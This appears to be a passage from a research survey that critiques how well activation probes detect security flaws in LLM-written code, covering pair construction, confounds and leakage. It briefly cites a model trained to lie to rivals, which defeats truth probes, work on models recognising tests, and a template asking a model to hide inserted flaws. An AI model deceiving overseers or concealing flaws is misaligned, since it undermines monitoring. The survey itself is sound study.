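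The probe for the 14-billion-parameter model classified every SQL injection test function correctly, but six in ten for out-of-bounds reads and for null-pointer dereferences (using a pointer that points to nothing). A 32-billion-parameter version showed the same divide when asked directly. It flagged 99% of functions with an SQL injection, along with about a third of their fixes, but at most 2% of vulnerable functions for the five types of flaw that occur only in C and C++. An SQL injection is often visible in a single line, where the program pastes a user's text into a query, whereas the safety of `p->data[i]` depends on what values `i` can take, which may be determined in another function. Good results on SQL injection may therefore be weak evidence of performance on harder flaws.

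### Showing both versions at once

Wendlinger and colleagues derived their security direction from a multiple-choice question. Their prompt contains both versions of a program, marked (A) and (B), and asks the model which snippet it chooses, without mentioning security. They supply the answer themselves, "(A)" in one run and "(B)" in another, and record the activations at the answer. They subtract the activations for the insecure choice from those for the secure choice.

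In one respect this matches the two runs more tightly than a before-and-after comparison. The model has read exactly the same text in both runs up to the answer, so the subject and length of that text cancel exactly. The remaining difference for program $i$ is

$$\mathbf{a}_{i,\text{secure}} - \mathbf{a}_{i,\text{insecure}} = \pm\boldsymbol{\lambda} + \mathbf{c}_i,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ is the effect of answering A instead of B, and $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the effect of choosing the secure snippet. The secure version is option A in about half the prompts, so $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ averages out.

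But $\mathbf{c}_i$ can include any property that distinguishes the chosen snippet from the other one. If secure snippets are usually longer, the activations at the answer could reflect that the model chose the longer snippet. In the Java set, the two versions differ by 159 characters on average. The pairs are also synthetic rather than human repairs.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for secure and insecure choices separated clearly at layer 15, but not at layers 5 or 25. Wendlinger and colleagues show this with histograms along one main direction of variation and do not report accuracy on held-out pairs. To check whether the direction depended on their dataset, they derived it again from two other sets of Python pairs. It is evidently not specific to one synthetic dataset, since the cosine similarity between these directions at layer 15 (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.58 to 0.75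 for Llama-3.1-8B and above 0.9 for StarCoder2.

The experiment supports the claim that when a model reads both versions, its activations at the answer depend on whether the chosen one is secure. The claim by Wendlinger and colleagues that models are "often aware" of flaws while generating them needs separate evidence, because a model writing code has no second version to compare with its own.

The paper's evidence is a single illustration of two password functions, one with secure hashing and one with MD5. It colours the three tokens whose activations align best with the security direction, which are all in the secure function, and the three that align worst, which are all in the insecure one. If the two functions had equal numbers of tokens and the alignments were random, this would happen about once in 64 tries, and more often if neighbouring tokens have similar alignments. The paper says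 the pattern appears often, but doesn't count how often it appears in other generated code.

Even a reliable pattern of this kind might show only that the model associates the name `md5` with insecure code, since the activations at that token depend on the token itself. The model need not represent that this function misuses MD5. MD5 is harmless in a program that only checks files for accidental damage. A proper test would report how often the insecure completion aligns worse with the direction than a secure completion of the same prompt. It would also compare programs that use MD5 safely with programs that use it unsafely.

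### A repair has a direction of its own

The repaired packet function is longer than the original. The same is true of the fixed version in 87.5% of the C and C++ pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk studied, so always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one gives the right answer for that share of pairs, without any analysis of the code. This rule was more accurate than all the linear probes that Cichoń and Dmitruk trained on averaged activations from 67 models, which ordered 76% to 83% of pairs correctly.

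This makes it harder to interpret the win rate of 87% to 88% that Melo and colleagues found. Vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average, but that doesn't rule out a preference for shorter code, because a few repairs that delete large blocks could produce that average even if most repairs add lines. Melo and colleagues controlled for length by removing the part of the activations that the number of characters predicts, and the peak AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 for all eight models. They give no corresponding figure for the win rate. AUROC mostly compares unrelated functions, whose lengths differ for reasons unconnected with security, so it is a poor test of whether length helps to order the two versions of one function.

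The direction hardly changes between layers 3 and 23, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993. This is also consistent with the direction reflecting a simple cue such as length, which could be present almost from the start. If the model computed security gradually, one might expect the direction to emerge later, as it does in the multiple-choice experiment.

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran two checks that help separate these possibilities. On 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%, the median probe still ordered 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only token counts. So the activations contain information beyond length and vocabulary. But on 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median probe fell to 55%. A probe that relied entirely on length would have got nearly all of these pairs wrong, while one that relied entirely on security should have done about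 as well as before. The result suggests that the probes combine signs of security with signs of added code, which usually agree but conflict in these pairs.

Length could also explain Wiryadi's win rates on new types of flaw, because he reports no control for it. Most of his probes use each activation's maximum over the function, and extra tokens give that maximum more chances to rise. The low rate of reversed pairs in Lbath and Amini's results doesn't rule out this explanation, since a probe that responded to added code would also rarely reverse a pair.

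Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may capture code change in general. Testing this would require pairs from edits unrelated to security, such as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour. If the direction ordered those pairs as consistently as it orders security fixes, it would be detecting edits in general. Such data are scarce for C. Melo and colleagues cite a C++ refactoring dataset with 16 examples.

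Better controls could clarify what a model's activations respond to when it reads a repair, but they couldn't show what happens when it writes code. Human programmers made the flaws in these datasets, often in long C functions written for a particular project. A model might never make the same mistakes, and it makes others that the datasets lack. It may also have seen these functions during training, as Cichoń and Dmitruk point out, since most public collections are older than the models. The fixed version stays in a project's later releases, so a model may have seen it more often than the vulnerable one, and a probe could detect that difference in familiarity. Sampling two completions from one prompt avoids the before-and-after order of a repair, because neither completion is an edit of the other.

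## Evidence from sampling one prompt many times

A language model that answers the same prompt ten times may include a security flaw in some answers and avoid it in others. In an example from Yan and Yao, a web application has to turn a visitor's text into a list of backups. One completion calls `eval(backup_list)`, which runs the visitor's text as code. Another calls `backup_list.split(',')`, which only splits the text at commas. The two completions are a sampled pair because the model under study wrote both from the same prompt.

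### From one prompt to a set of pairs

Building a dataset of sampled pairs takes seven steps:

1. Choose programming tasks in which a flaw is possible, and write a prompt for each that doesn't mention security.
2. Sample $n$ completions of each prompt at a temperature above 0. At 0, they would all be the same.
3. Label each completion secure or insecure, using an attack or a static analyser.
4. Remove duplicates, since a model may write the same short function several times and the copies add no evidence.
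5. Discard every prompt whose completions are all secure or all insecure.
6. Pair secure completions with insecure ones from the same prompt, either using each completion once or forming every possible combination.
7. Run the model on the prompt followed by each completion, and record the activations.

Discarding one-sided prompts can remove most of the data. Suppose that each completion of a prompt has probability $p$ of being insecure. The completions are separate draws, so all $n$ are insecure with probability $p^n$ and all are secure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Therefore

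$$P(\text{both outcomes}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

If $k$ completions are insecure, they form $k(n-k)$ combinations with the secure ones. Averaged over all possible values of $k$, that is $n(n-1)p(1-p)$ pairs per prompt. For ten completions, before removing duplicates:

| Chance that a completion is insecure | Chance of both outcomes | Average pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 22.5 |
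| 10% | 65% | 8.1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9 |

The table also holds with secure and insecure swapped, so a prompt that produces insecure code 99% of the time is as unlikely to yield both outcomes as one that does so 1% of the time. Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting both, but slowly. When 1% of completions are insecure, 100 completions give a 63% chance, and reaching 90% takes about 230.

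Top-p, a common sampling setting, can keep rare flaws from appearing in the samples. The software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches a limit, and draws only from those. Yan and Yao use a limit of 0.95. If a model gives `True` a probability of 97% after `verify=`, `True` reaches the limit alone and `False` never appears. Without the limit, ten completions that all reached this choice would include at least one `False` 26% of the time.

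The number of pairs can also give a false impression of how much data there is. Three insecure and seven secure completions make 21 pairs, but those pairs contain only ten pieces of code. Each insecure completion appears in seven of them, so one odd completion affects a third of the pairs. The average of the 21 differences is just the mean of three vectors minus the mean of seven. If the noise in each completion has variance $s^2$ along the chosen direction, the average has variance

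$$\frac{s^2}{3} + \frac{s^2}{7} = \frac{10}{21}s^2.$$

$N$ pairs with no code in common would give a variance of $2s^2/N$, so the 21 pairs are only as informative as 4.2 such pairs. This five-to-one ratio holds for any split of ten completions into secure and insecure. Even 4.2 is too high if a flaw affects activations differently from task to task, because all 21 pairs come from one task.

### Borderline prompts and the cost of temperature

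The remaining prompts are borderline cases, for which the model produces both secure and insecure completions fairly often. If researchers pair every secure completion with every insecure one from the same prompt, the most evenly divided prompts contribute the most pairs. A prompt with five insecure completions out of ten supplies 25 pairs, while a prompt with one supplies nine.

This selection limits what the results can show. If a model uses MD5 every time it stores a password, that task drops out of the dataset, even though a monitor would be especially useful there. A model that never writes the secure version may also be less likely to represent the difference between the two versions, perhaps because it never learned that MD5 is unsafe for passwords. Success on sampled pairs therefore shows only that a probe works on flaws the model can avoid, and the probe may do worse on flaws the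 model always commits.

On tasks that risk some important flaws, sampling rarely produces a working, secure solution. Wu and colleagues found a 0.7% success rate on tasks that risk exposing private information. If every such task had that rate, ten samples would include a working, secure solution for about 7% of them.

Raising the temperature lets more prompts produce both secure and insecure completions. Suppose one choice between two tokens decides whether the code is secure, and the insecure token has a probability of 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, its probability is about 4.5%, and the chance of getting both outcomes in ten samples rises from 10% to 37%.

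Sampling at a higher temperature produces code that differs more from what the model would write in normal use, and more of it is broken. Yan and Yao measured how often code from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked on a separate set of 274 tasks. Averaged over five types of flaw, the rate was 58% at temperature 0 and 41% at 0.7 with top-p sampling, and it fell for every type. They sampled their pairs at 1.0 and did not require either version to work, so some of the secure completions may be secure only because they fail to do the task.

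Higher temperatures also increase the noise within a pair. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes how two samples from one prompt may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms. A change of algorithm alters the activations in many ways unrelated to the flaw, so researchers need more pairs to measure the effect of security.

Studies disagree about whether a higher temperature makes code less secure. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents a method for making generated code safer, found that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the rate of secure and correct code by 11.77%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) found that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 improved security by an average of 38.2 percentage points. Secure patterns that were rare in the training data appeared in 28.7% of the generated code at temperature 1 and 12.4% at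 temperature 0.

Both results make sense if raising the temperature mainly makes a model's less likely completions more common. Extra randomness would then add flaws when the most likely completion is secure, as it often should be for a model trained to write safe code, and add secure alternatives when it is insecure. The ranking of prompts by risk may be more stable than the vulnerability rates. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compared clear prompts with increasingly careless ones and found that temperature changed the rates, but worse prompts still generally led to more flaws.

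### The CodeSec-Pairs dataset

Yan and Yao provide the main example of applying this method to security. They took Python tasks from four existing collections and sampled ten completions of each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 1.0. They instructed the model to act as a professional Python developer and write correct, clean code that could plausibly run in production. They also told it to leave out comments, which should prevent remarks such as "not safe for production" that would reveal the label.

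The CodeSec-Pairs dataset has 4,260 sampled pairs, each matching a secure completion with an insecure one sampled from the same prompt. A static analyser labelled the completions, and duplicates were removed before matching. The dataset also has 5,082 pairs whose insecure version came from a prompt that asked for a flaw, but these were not used to train the probes.

The dataset covers improper certificate validation (CWE-295) and four other types of flaw. Path traversal (CWE-22) lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) lets one visitor's text run as a program in another visitor's browser. Code injection (CWE-94) runs a user's text as code on the server, as `eval` does in the backup example. Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) rebuilds objects from untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code.

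| Type of flaw | Sampled pairs | Fewest prompts needed | Best layer for a probe (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 1,344 | 54 | 11 |
| Cross-site scripting | 1,723 | 69 | 10 |
| Code injection | 400 | 16 | 9 |
| Improper certificate validation | 393 | 16 | 32 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 400 | 16 | 9 |

Path traversal and cross-site scripting supply 72% of the pairs. Yan and Yao do not state how many different prompts the pairs come from. The third column gives a lower bound on that number, since ten completions of one prompt can make at most 25 pairs. The 400 code injection pairs could come from as few as 16 prompts or as many as 400, and the evidence would be much weaker if they came from only 16.

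The yield depends on the tasks as well as the type of flaw. Yan and Yao attribute the small sets for code injection and unsafe deserialization to the model being less likely to write these flaws when given an ordinary prompt. But at temperature 0 on the separate set of tasks, the same model wrote insecure code in 51% of code injection tasks and 65% of deserialization tasks.

### What the probes found

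For each type of flaw and each layer, Yan and Yao trained a linear probe to label single completions as secure or insecure. They trained on 80% of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other 20%, the validation set. The probes reached 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. Chance is 50% because every pair has one secure and one insecure completion.

These figures are higher than most results on human-written code. For example, Lbath and Amini reported 59% to 60% for single functions, and Yu and colleagues got 68% with a model of similar size. Neither comparison is direct, because the programming languages, flaws and lengths of code differ.

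Yan and Yao do not report a paired win rate, but it can be estimated roughly from accuracy with the simple model used earlier for AUROC. If the score doesn't vary between tasks, accuracies of 71% and 87% on single completions correspond to win rates of about 78% and 94%. Variation between tasks would lower the accuracy but not the win rate, so the same accuracies would then imply higher win rates.

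For four of the five types of flaw, the best layer was between 9 and 11, about a third of the way through the model. For improper certificate validation, it was the last layer. Activations there feed directly into the scores for the next token, so a probe could do well by detecting that the model is about to write `False`. This would explain the difference, but the accuracies alone can't confirm it.

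Yan and Yao also trained probes on the model's attention heads. An attention head is a small component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer, or 1,024 in all, and each produces 128 numbers per token. For improper certificate validation, probes on 960 heads were at least 65% accurate. No probe reached that accuracy for path traversal, and the other three types of flaw fell in between.

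This contrast fits how the flaws look in code. A program that skips certificate checks often contains `verify=False`, and a secure one often leaves that argument out, so almost any head that carries information about nearby words could reveal the difference. Path traversal has no such standard phrase. Whether `open(path)` is safe depends on where `path` came from and what the program did to it first.

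Still, a probe on a whole layer detected path traversal with at least 71% accuracy. Many heads may each carry a little information, which the layer probe combines. The layer probe also has 4,096 weights instead of 128, so it may instead be memorising details of individual tasks. Choosing between these explanations depends on how Yan and Yao split their data.

### Whether the validation code was new

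According to their appendix, Yan and Yao split the pairs for each type of flaw 80/20. They do not mention keeping all of a prompt's completions on the same side of the split. If they split the pairs at random, the accuracies could be too high for two reasons.

First, the same completion could be in both the training and validation sets. If the dataset includes all 21 pairs from the prompt with three insecure and seven secure completions, the insecure completion in a validation pair also belongs to six other pairs, and at least one of them is almost certain to be in the training set. The secure completion belongs to two other pairs, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 96%. The probe would then have trained on most of the validation code.

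The accuracies are some evidence against reuse on this scale. A code injection probe has 4,096 weights and at most 640 training completions, so it could in principle label every training example correctly. If nearly all the validation examples were also training examples, one might expect an accuracy close to 100%, not 71% to 87%. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because training might have stopped before the probe fitted the data that closely.

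Second, even if no completion were in both sets, the probe could learn contrasts that hold only for particular tasks. Recognising the prompt alone would not help, because each prompt supplies equal numbers of secure and insecure examples. However, in one of the path traversal pairs, the insecure version saves product reviews to files and the secure version saves them to a database. If most completions of that prompt follow the same pattern, a probe that has learned from some of them to associate files with insecure code and databases with secure code will label the rest correctly. That rule would be useless on a task where both versions use files. If the probe relied on such rules, the reported accuracy would measure how well it labels further samples from familiar tasks, which is easier than labelling samples from new ones.

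A smaller problem is how Yan and Yao chose the probes. They trained for 200 rounds, kept the version that scored best on the validation pairs, and used the same score to choose the best layer. The three smaller sets have only about 160 validation completions each, so the margin of error is roughly six points even if the completions are all independent. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select scores that were high by chance. Choosing the layer this way may have little effect, since Lbath and Amini found that it changed their accuracy by less than half a point, but Lbath and Amini had far more data.

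Splitting the data by prompt would remove both kinds of overlap, and a third set of prompts, not used until the end, would remove the bias from choosing the best probe. Until someone repeats the measurement that way, 71% to 87% is best taken as an upper estimate of how well these probes would work on new tasks. The steering experiments by Yan and Yao use separate tasks, so they test the directions computed from these pairs more independently.

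The evidence from probes also rests on a single model. For Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Yan and Yao collected 300 sampled pairs for each type of flaw, or 1,500 in total, plus 200 for each type using the prompt that asks for a flaw. They used these pairs for steering and did not report probe accuracies. Reusing Llama's pairs would have required less sampling, but the code would not have been Qwen's own, and the prompts might not have been borderline for Qwen. On the separate set of tasks, at temperature 0, Llama wrote insecure code in 6% of certificate validation tasks and Qwen in 20%, but for unsafe deserialization the rates were 65% for Llama and 35% for Qwen.

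### Reading code that already exists

Because Yan and Yao average the activations over the whole completion, the input to their probes includes information about the finished code, including the flaw. A probe could succeed by detecting names like `eval` and `pickle`, as with `md5` in the password example, even if the model had no internal sign of danger before it wrote them.

The results therefore support only a limited version of the claim about writing, namely that after the model has written a flaw, its activations differ from those for a secure answer to the same prompt. They may differ only because the words do. A classifier trained on the words of each completion alone would show how much information the activations add, but Yan and Yao do not report one.

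Two samples from the same prompt can also differ in other properties of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared correct and incorrect answers to the same reasoning question. In 185 of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier, and the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 76% of those pairs. In the other 52 pairs, it did so only 52% of the time. Much of the probe's apparent ability to detect correctness may therefore have come from differences in when the answers stated their conclusions, which sampling from one prompt does not hold constant.

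### Other ways to fill the two halves of a pair

Few studies of code security use sampled pairs, but related studies show the effect of obtaining one or both versions another way. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) studied whether code works rather than whether it is secure. For the HumanEval benchmark, they sampled ten solutions to each of 164 tasks from each of three small models at temperature 1, then kept the 151 tasks with at least three failures among the 30 attempts. The correct version in each pair was the benchmark's reference solution, so they could use a task even if no model solved it.

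Ribeiro and colleagues always took the correct code from the benchmark and the incorrect code from a model. This raises the yield efficiently, but it makes authorship a confound. Given one reference solution and three failed attempts, the direction they computed picked the correct program in 41% to 61% of HumanEval tasks, compared with about 30% for random choice. Some of that advantage could come from the style of the reference solutions rather than their correctness.

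A second experiment is harder to explain that way because it ranked model-generated solutions. On HumanEval, choosing the top-ranked solution improved the success rate by an average of 21.3% over taking a single answer, compared with 17.7% for an existing ranking method. Ribeiro and colleagues computed the direction from tasks that were not in the test set, so overlap between prompts can't explain the result.

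*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) builds its pairs without sampling from the probed model. Five GPT models wrote 12,000 short programs that use cryptography, and GPT-5.6-Sol turned each into a secure and an insecure version that differ in one decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or the broken hash function SHA-1. Rewriting each pair in four code structures gave 48,000 pairs, spread equally over ten kinds of misuse and four programming languages. This method doesn't require borderline prompts, and the two versions in each pair can differ in little besides the flaw.

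With so little noise, the security effect is easy to see. Lu and colleagues computed one direction for each of five models and tested it on 3,600 programs not used to compute it, keeping all four variants of a program on the same side of the split. The difference between the secure and insecure versions had the expected sign for 89% to 98% of the programs. But the probed models didn't write this code, and the two versions often differ by a name that gives away which is secure, so the result is about how models represent code they read.

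The same data cast doubt on the idea of one strong security direction. Average differences for the same misuse in different programming languages had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, but those for different misuses in the same language had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13. Yan and Yao trained a separate probe for each type of flaw, so the probes' accuracies don't show whether the five probes rely on anything in common.

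Sampled answers are also useful outside interpretability research. *From SFT to RL* (2026) samples eight answers to each question about vulnerable code and pairs better answers with worse ones to train a model that detects flaws. *SPLASH* (2026) considers how to choose the program most likely to be secure and working from several written for the same task. A developer making that choice needs a ranking within a prompt, so a probe with a high win rate could help even if it judged isolated programs poorly.

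Such a ranking is possible only after the programs have begun to differ, so predictions made before any code exists have to be tested across different prompts. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, read Qwen3-4B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt for 444 programming tasks. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.881, or 0.842 after adjusting for prompt length.

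Those figures come only from comparisons between different tasks, so the probe may be detecting which tasks are hard. Prompts that describe the same task in slightly different words would be a stricter test, provided the changes were enough to switch the code between secure and insecure.

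## Evidence from small changes to the prompt

If a typo in a prompt switches a model from secure to insecure code, the two completions form a matched pair. Unlike completions sampled from the same prompt, these follow different prompts, so researchers can probe for a difference in the activations before the model writes any code. Researchers can also switch the outcome by mentioning security in one of the prompts, but a probe can then succeed by detecting the mention. The more information a change adds about security, the weaker the evidence that the probe has detected anything about the code.

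### Typos that switch the code

Sternfeld and colleagues damaged the prompts of CWEval, a benchmark that has a functional test and a security test for every task. They edited each token by replacing one character with a random letter, replacing three characters, or swapping the whole token for one that the model represents similarly. They made six variants of each edit, so every token had 18 damaged versions. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 damaged prompts.

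They gave these prompts to CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B, in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. With unedited prompts, the share of tasks that ended in working, secure code ranged from 10% for CodeLlama in C to 56% for Qwen3-Coder in Python, so edits could improve or worsen the results. Edits did both, but more often made the results worse. In Python, many tasks had outcomes that changed with some edits, but only a small share of the edits to each task had this effect. In Go, fewer tasks were affected, but a large share of the edits to those tasks changed the outcome.

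One Python task asks for a function that unpacks a tar archive into a folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code that checked that every file would land inside the folder before extracting anything. The model left out the check when the word "otherwise," in the prompt was changed to "otherwiseV", an edit unrelated to files, paths or attackers. Without the check, an archive containing a path such as `../../etc/passwd` could write outside the folder.

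However, a tiny change to the prompt can still cause larger changes in the code. The insecure function also starts with two new checks, that the archive exists and that the folder exists, so the pair differs in more than the flaw, as sampled pairs usually do.

Some random edits also change what the prompt means. For example, one task asks for C code that builds a web address from a subdomain the user types. Garbling the sample inputs and outputs in that prompt led Qwen3-Coder to drop its character-by-character check of the subdomain. The garbled samples give the model different information about which inputs are valid, so the two completions no longer answer quite the same task.

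Sternfeld and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0. Repeating the original prompts three times gave inconsistent results in only 2 of 324 cases, so random variation can't explain the changes. But temperature 0 can make a small effect look large. Suppose a model gives the secure token a probability of 50.5% and the insecure one 49.5%. At temperature 0 the code is always secure, but an edit that shifts one percentage point to the insecure token makes it always insecure. With ordinary sampling, the same edit would hardly change the risk.

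In a second experiment, at temperature 0.8, Sternfeld and colleagues sampled ten completions of every original and damaged prompt. They tested whether the success rates differed by more than chance, correcting for the many comparisons. In every combination of model and language, some tasks still had edits with a significant effect. With ten completions per prompt, only a large change in the rate can pass such a test, so at least some typos substantially affect risk.

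### Predicting the outcome before any code exists

Sternfeld and colleagues then recorded the activations at the last token of each damaged prompt and trained probes to predict whether the code would be both working and secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of flaw, language and model in which at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome. They used linear probes for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, but a small neural network did better for Qwen3-Coder.

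The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each model. Each AUROC compares damaged versions of the same prompt, so unlike the score of Di Cicco's probe, it cannot be raised by recognising which tasks are hard.

A probe could still gain accuracy by recognising which word is damaged. Sternfeld and colleagues held out 20% of the prompts for testing, but they don't mention keeping all 18 versions of a token on the same side of the split. If they didn't, then for each test prompt, about 14 of the other 17 versions were available for training. For a few tokens, nearly every edit changes the outcome. A probe that learns to detect damage to such a token will predict the remaining versions correctly without any information about security. This can't explain all of the result, because for most tokens only a few of the 18 versions had an effect. Holding out all versions of a token together would show how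 much of the probe's accuracy comes from detecting damage.

The scores varied by type of flaw, and Sternfeld and colleagues divided the flaws into two groups. In the input-handling group, untrusted text reaches something sensitive, such as a database query or a file path, and the usual fix adds a check or a conversion. In the insecure-defaults group, the usual fix changes one setting to a safer value, such as a stronger algorithm or a longer key. The average AUROC was 0.753 for input handling and 0.674 for insecure defaults, a significant difference (p = 0.009). Command injection, an input-handling flaw, scored 0.830, while weak DSA keys, an insecure default, scored 0.584.

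Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model makes structural choices before it starts writing. Adding a check changes the shape of the function, so the model would have to make that choice early, and the choice would be detectable at the end of the prompt. A key length is one number in a call that otherwise stays the same, so the model could make that choice when it reaches the number.

### Whether structural choices come first

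The probes' target makes this explanation hard to test, because code can fail by not working as well as by being insecure. Suppose that 80% of the failures are broken programs and 20% are working programs with a flaw. A probe that separates successes from broken programs with an AUROC of 0.75, and can't separate them from insecure programs at all, would score

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.70.$$

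That matches the reported average, although this probe has no information about security.

Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the code works, and found nearly the same pattern:

| What the probe predicts | Input handling | Insecure defaults | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 0.753 | 0.674 | 0.009 |
| Working | 0.731 | 0.675 | 0.031 |

The gap between the groups remains when the label does not depend on security. It may reflect how predictable working code is in each kind of task rather than when the model makes security decisions. A better test would use only prompts that led to working code and check whether the probe can identify which of those programs are insecure. Sternfeld and colleagues counted edits that changed security but not functionality, but they report no probe for them.

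Another weakness is that Sternfeld and colleagues assigned the flaws to groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, since they introduce the groups by describing where the highest and lowest scores cluster. The p-value is valid only if the scores did not influence the grouping.

Some of the group assignments are also debatable. A forged signature and a text designed to make a pattern search run for hours both arrive as untrusted input, but the flaws they exploit are in the insecure-defaults group. Moving these two flaws to the input-handling group would cut the gap from 0.079 to 0.041 and raise the p-value to about 0.10. Sternfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping needs independent verification.

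Even a real gap would not show that the model leaves some choices undecided. At temperature 0, the prompt determines all of the code, including every key length. The model uses the activations of all the prompt's tokens when it generates code, so information about a key length could be present at an earlier token and absent from the last one. A low score at the last token shows only that the probe couldn't find the information there.

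Sternfeld and colleagues propose training probes on activations recorded while the model writes. If their explanation is right, predictions should improve for insecure defaults and stay about the same for input handling. They have not run this test, but Lu and colleagues' pairs of cryptographic programs show that such insecure choices are easy to detect in finished code. In 38 to 40 of the 40 combinations of misuse and language, depending on the model, the average shift in activations was closest to the shift for the same misuse (such as a 1,024-bit RSA key) in the other languages.

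The number `1024`, like the name `md5`, can reveal whether the code is secure once the model has written it. The proposed experiment would have to read the activations just before that token to find out when the model makes the choice.

### Prompts that ask for a flaw

Asking for insecure code is a more direct way to get it than inserting typos. Yan and Yao did this to make the 5,082 pairs they held out from probe training. In each pair, the secure version answers an ordinary prompt, and the insecure version answers the same task with an added instruction, such as "skip input validation". Their full template includes a vulnerability type, a description of it, and an instruction to work it in naturally without mentioning it.

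These cross-prompt pairs match the task, but the instruction varies along with security. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the effect of the instruction on the activations, then

$$\mathbf{a}_{i,1} = \mathbf{t}_i + \boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{e}_{i,1}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{i,0} = \mathbf{t}_i + \mathbf{e}_{i,0}.$$

Subtracting removes the task effect $\mathbf{t}_i$ but leaves $\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{u}$. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the instruction is present in every insecure example and absent from every secure one. A probe could label all the pairs correctly by detecting the instruction, even if it had no information about the code. As with password storage and network clients, the data fill only two of four cells:

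| | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for a flaw | Collected | Missing |
| Ordinary prompt | Missing | Collected |

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this problem perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game in which a model has to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained only on ally cases ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards in rival cases, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, although it had about twice as many training examples.

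The same remedy would work for code. Adding insecure completions of ordinary prompts and secure completions of prompts that ask for a flaw would fill the missing cells, and the two labels would then differ often enough to tell them apart. Yan and Yao sampled and labelled ten completions for each prompt of both kinds, so they may already have the data.

In the experiments that used cross-prompt pairs, Yan and Yao put both versions of the code after the ordinary prompt and then ran the model on them, so the instruction could no longer affect the activations directly. It could still affect them indirectly through the code. A model told to include a flaw may write a more blatant one than it would by accident, or change other parts of the code to accommodate it.

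An instruction to write secure code has side effects. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents build web applications from 100 specifications, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, security scanners reported about a third fewer problems, but the applications declared twice as many outside packages.

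Many of the additions had nothing to do with the task. In 38 of the pairs, the specification involved no user accounts, yet 36 of the 38 applications written with the security paragraph declared a login or session package, compared with 17 without it. A probe trained on such pairs could identify the more secure application by its login code. Andročec suggests also comparing against an unrelated paragraph of the same length and a version that asks for the same protections but forbids new packages.

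The exact wording of an instruction can also matter. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction contrasted prompts that presented a task as a test with prompts that presented it as real use, and Noël tried 36 combinations of wording. Directions computed from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those computed from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. If instructions about security behave in the same way, a direction based on one phrase will mostly reflect that phrase, and researchers will need many phrasings to find what those phrasings have in common.

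Yan and Yao's data suggest that naming security in the prompt may change activations quite differently from the way they vary between samples. In a separate experiment, they added a list of pitfalls to the prompt and examined the cases where this changed the code from insecure to secure. For each of five types of flaw, they compared the resulting shift in activations with the direction computed from sampled pairs, both measured at the attention head that most influenced whether the model preferred secure code. The cosine similarity was between -0.02 and 0.02 for all five. Both directions run from insecure to secure code, so a common security effect should have made them align.

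This is evidence against treating the two methods as interchangeable, but it comes from one head per flaw and sometimes from very few cases. For certificate validation, the model wrote insecure code in only 3 of the 51 tasks before Yan and Yao added the list, so at most three could have changed to secure.

### When the label is in the prompt

Placing the code after an ordinary prompt doesn't help researchers who record activations from the prompt itself. An amateur study of SQL injection recorded prompt activations in Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It used 22 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt designed to produce secure code and one designed to produce insecure code, and computed a mean-difference direction from the activations at the last prompt token.

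One insecure prompt labels its sample code as insecure in a comment, puts the word "insecure" in the function's name, and asks the model to complete the insecure function. A secure prompt lists several database queries that use placeholders, which keep a user's text separate from the command. The direction can therefore include the effects of the word "insecure" and of the sample code in the prompts.

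Adding this direction to Phi-1.5's activations while it wrote queries raised the share of secure completions from 33% to 83% on 18 other prompts, most of which didn't mention security. But a direction that represented only a preference for placeholders, copied from the sample queries, could have the same effect.

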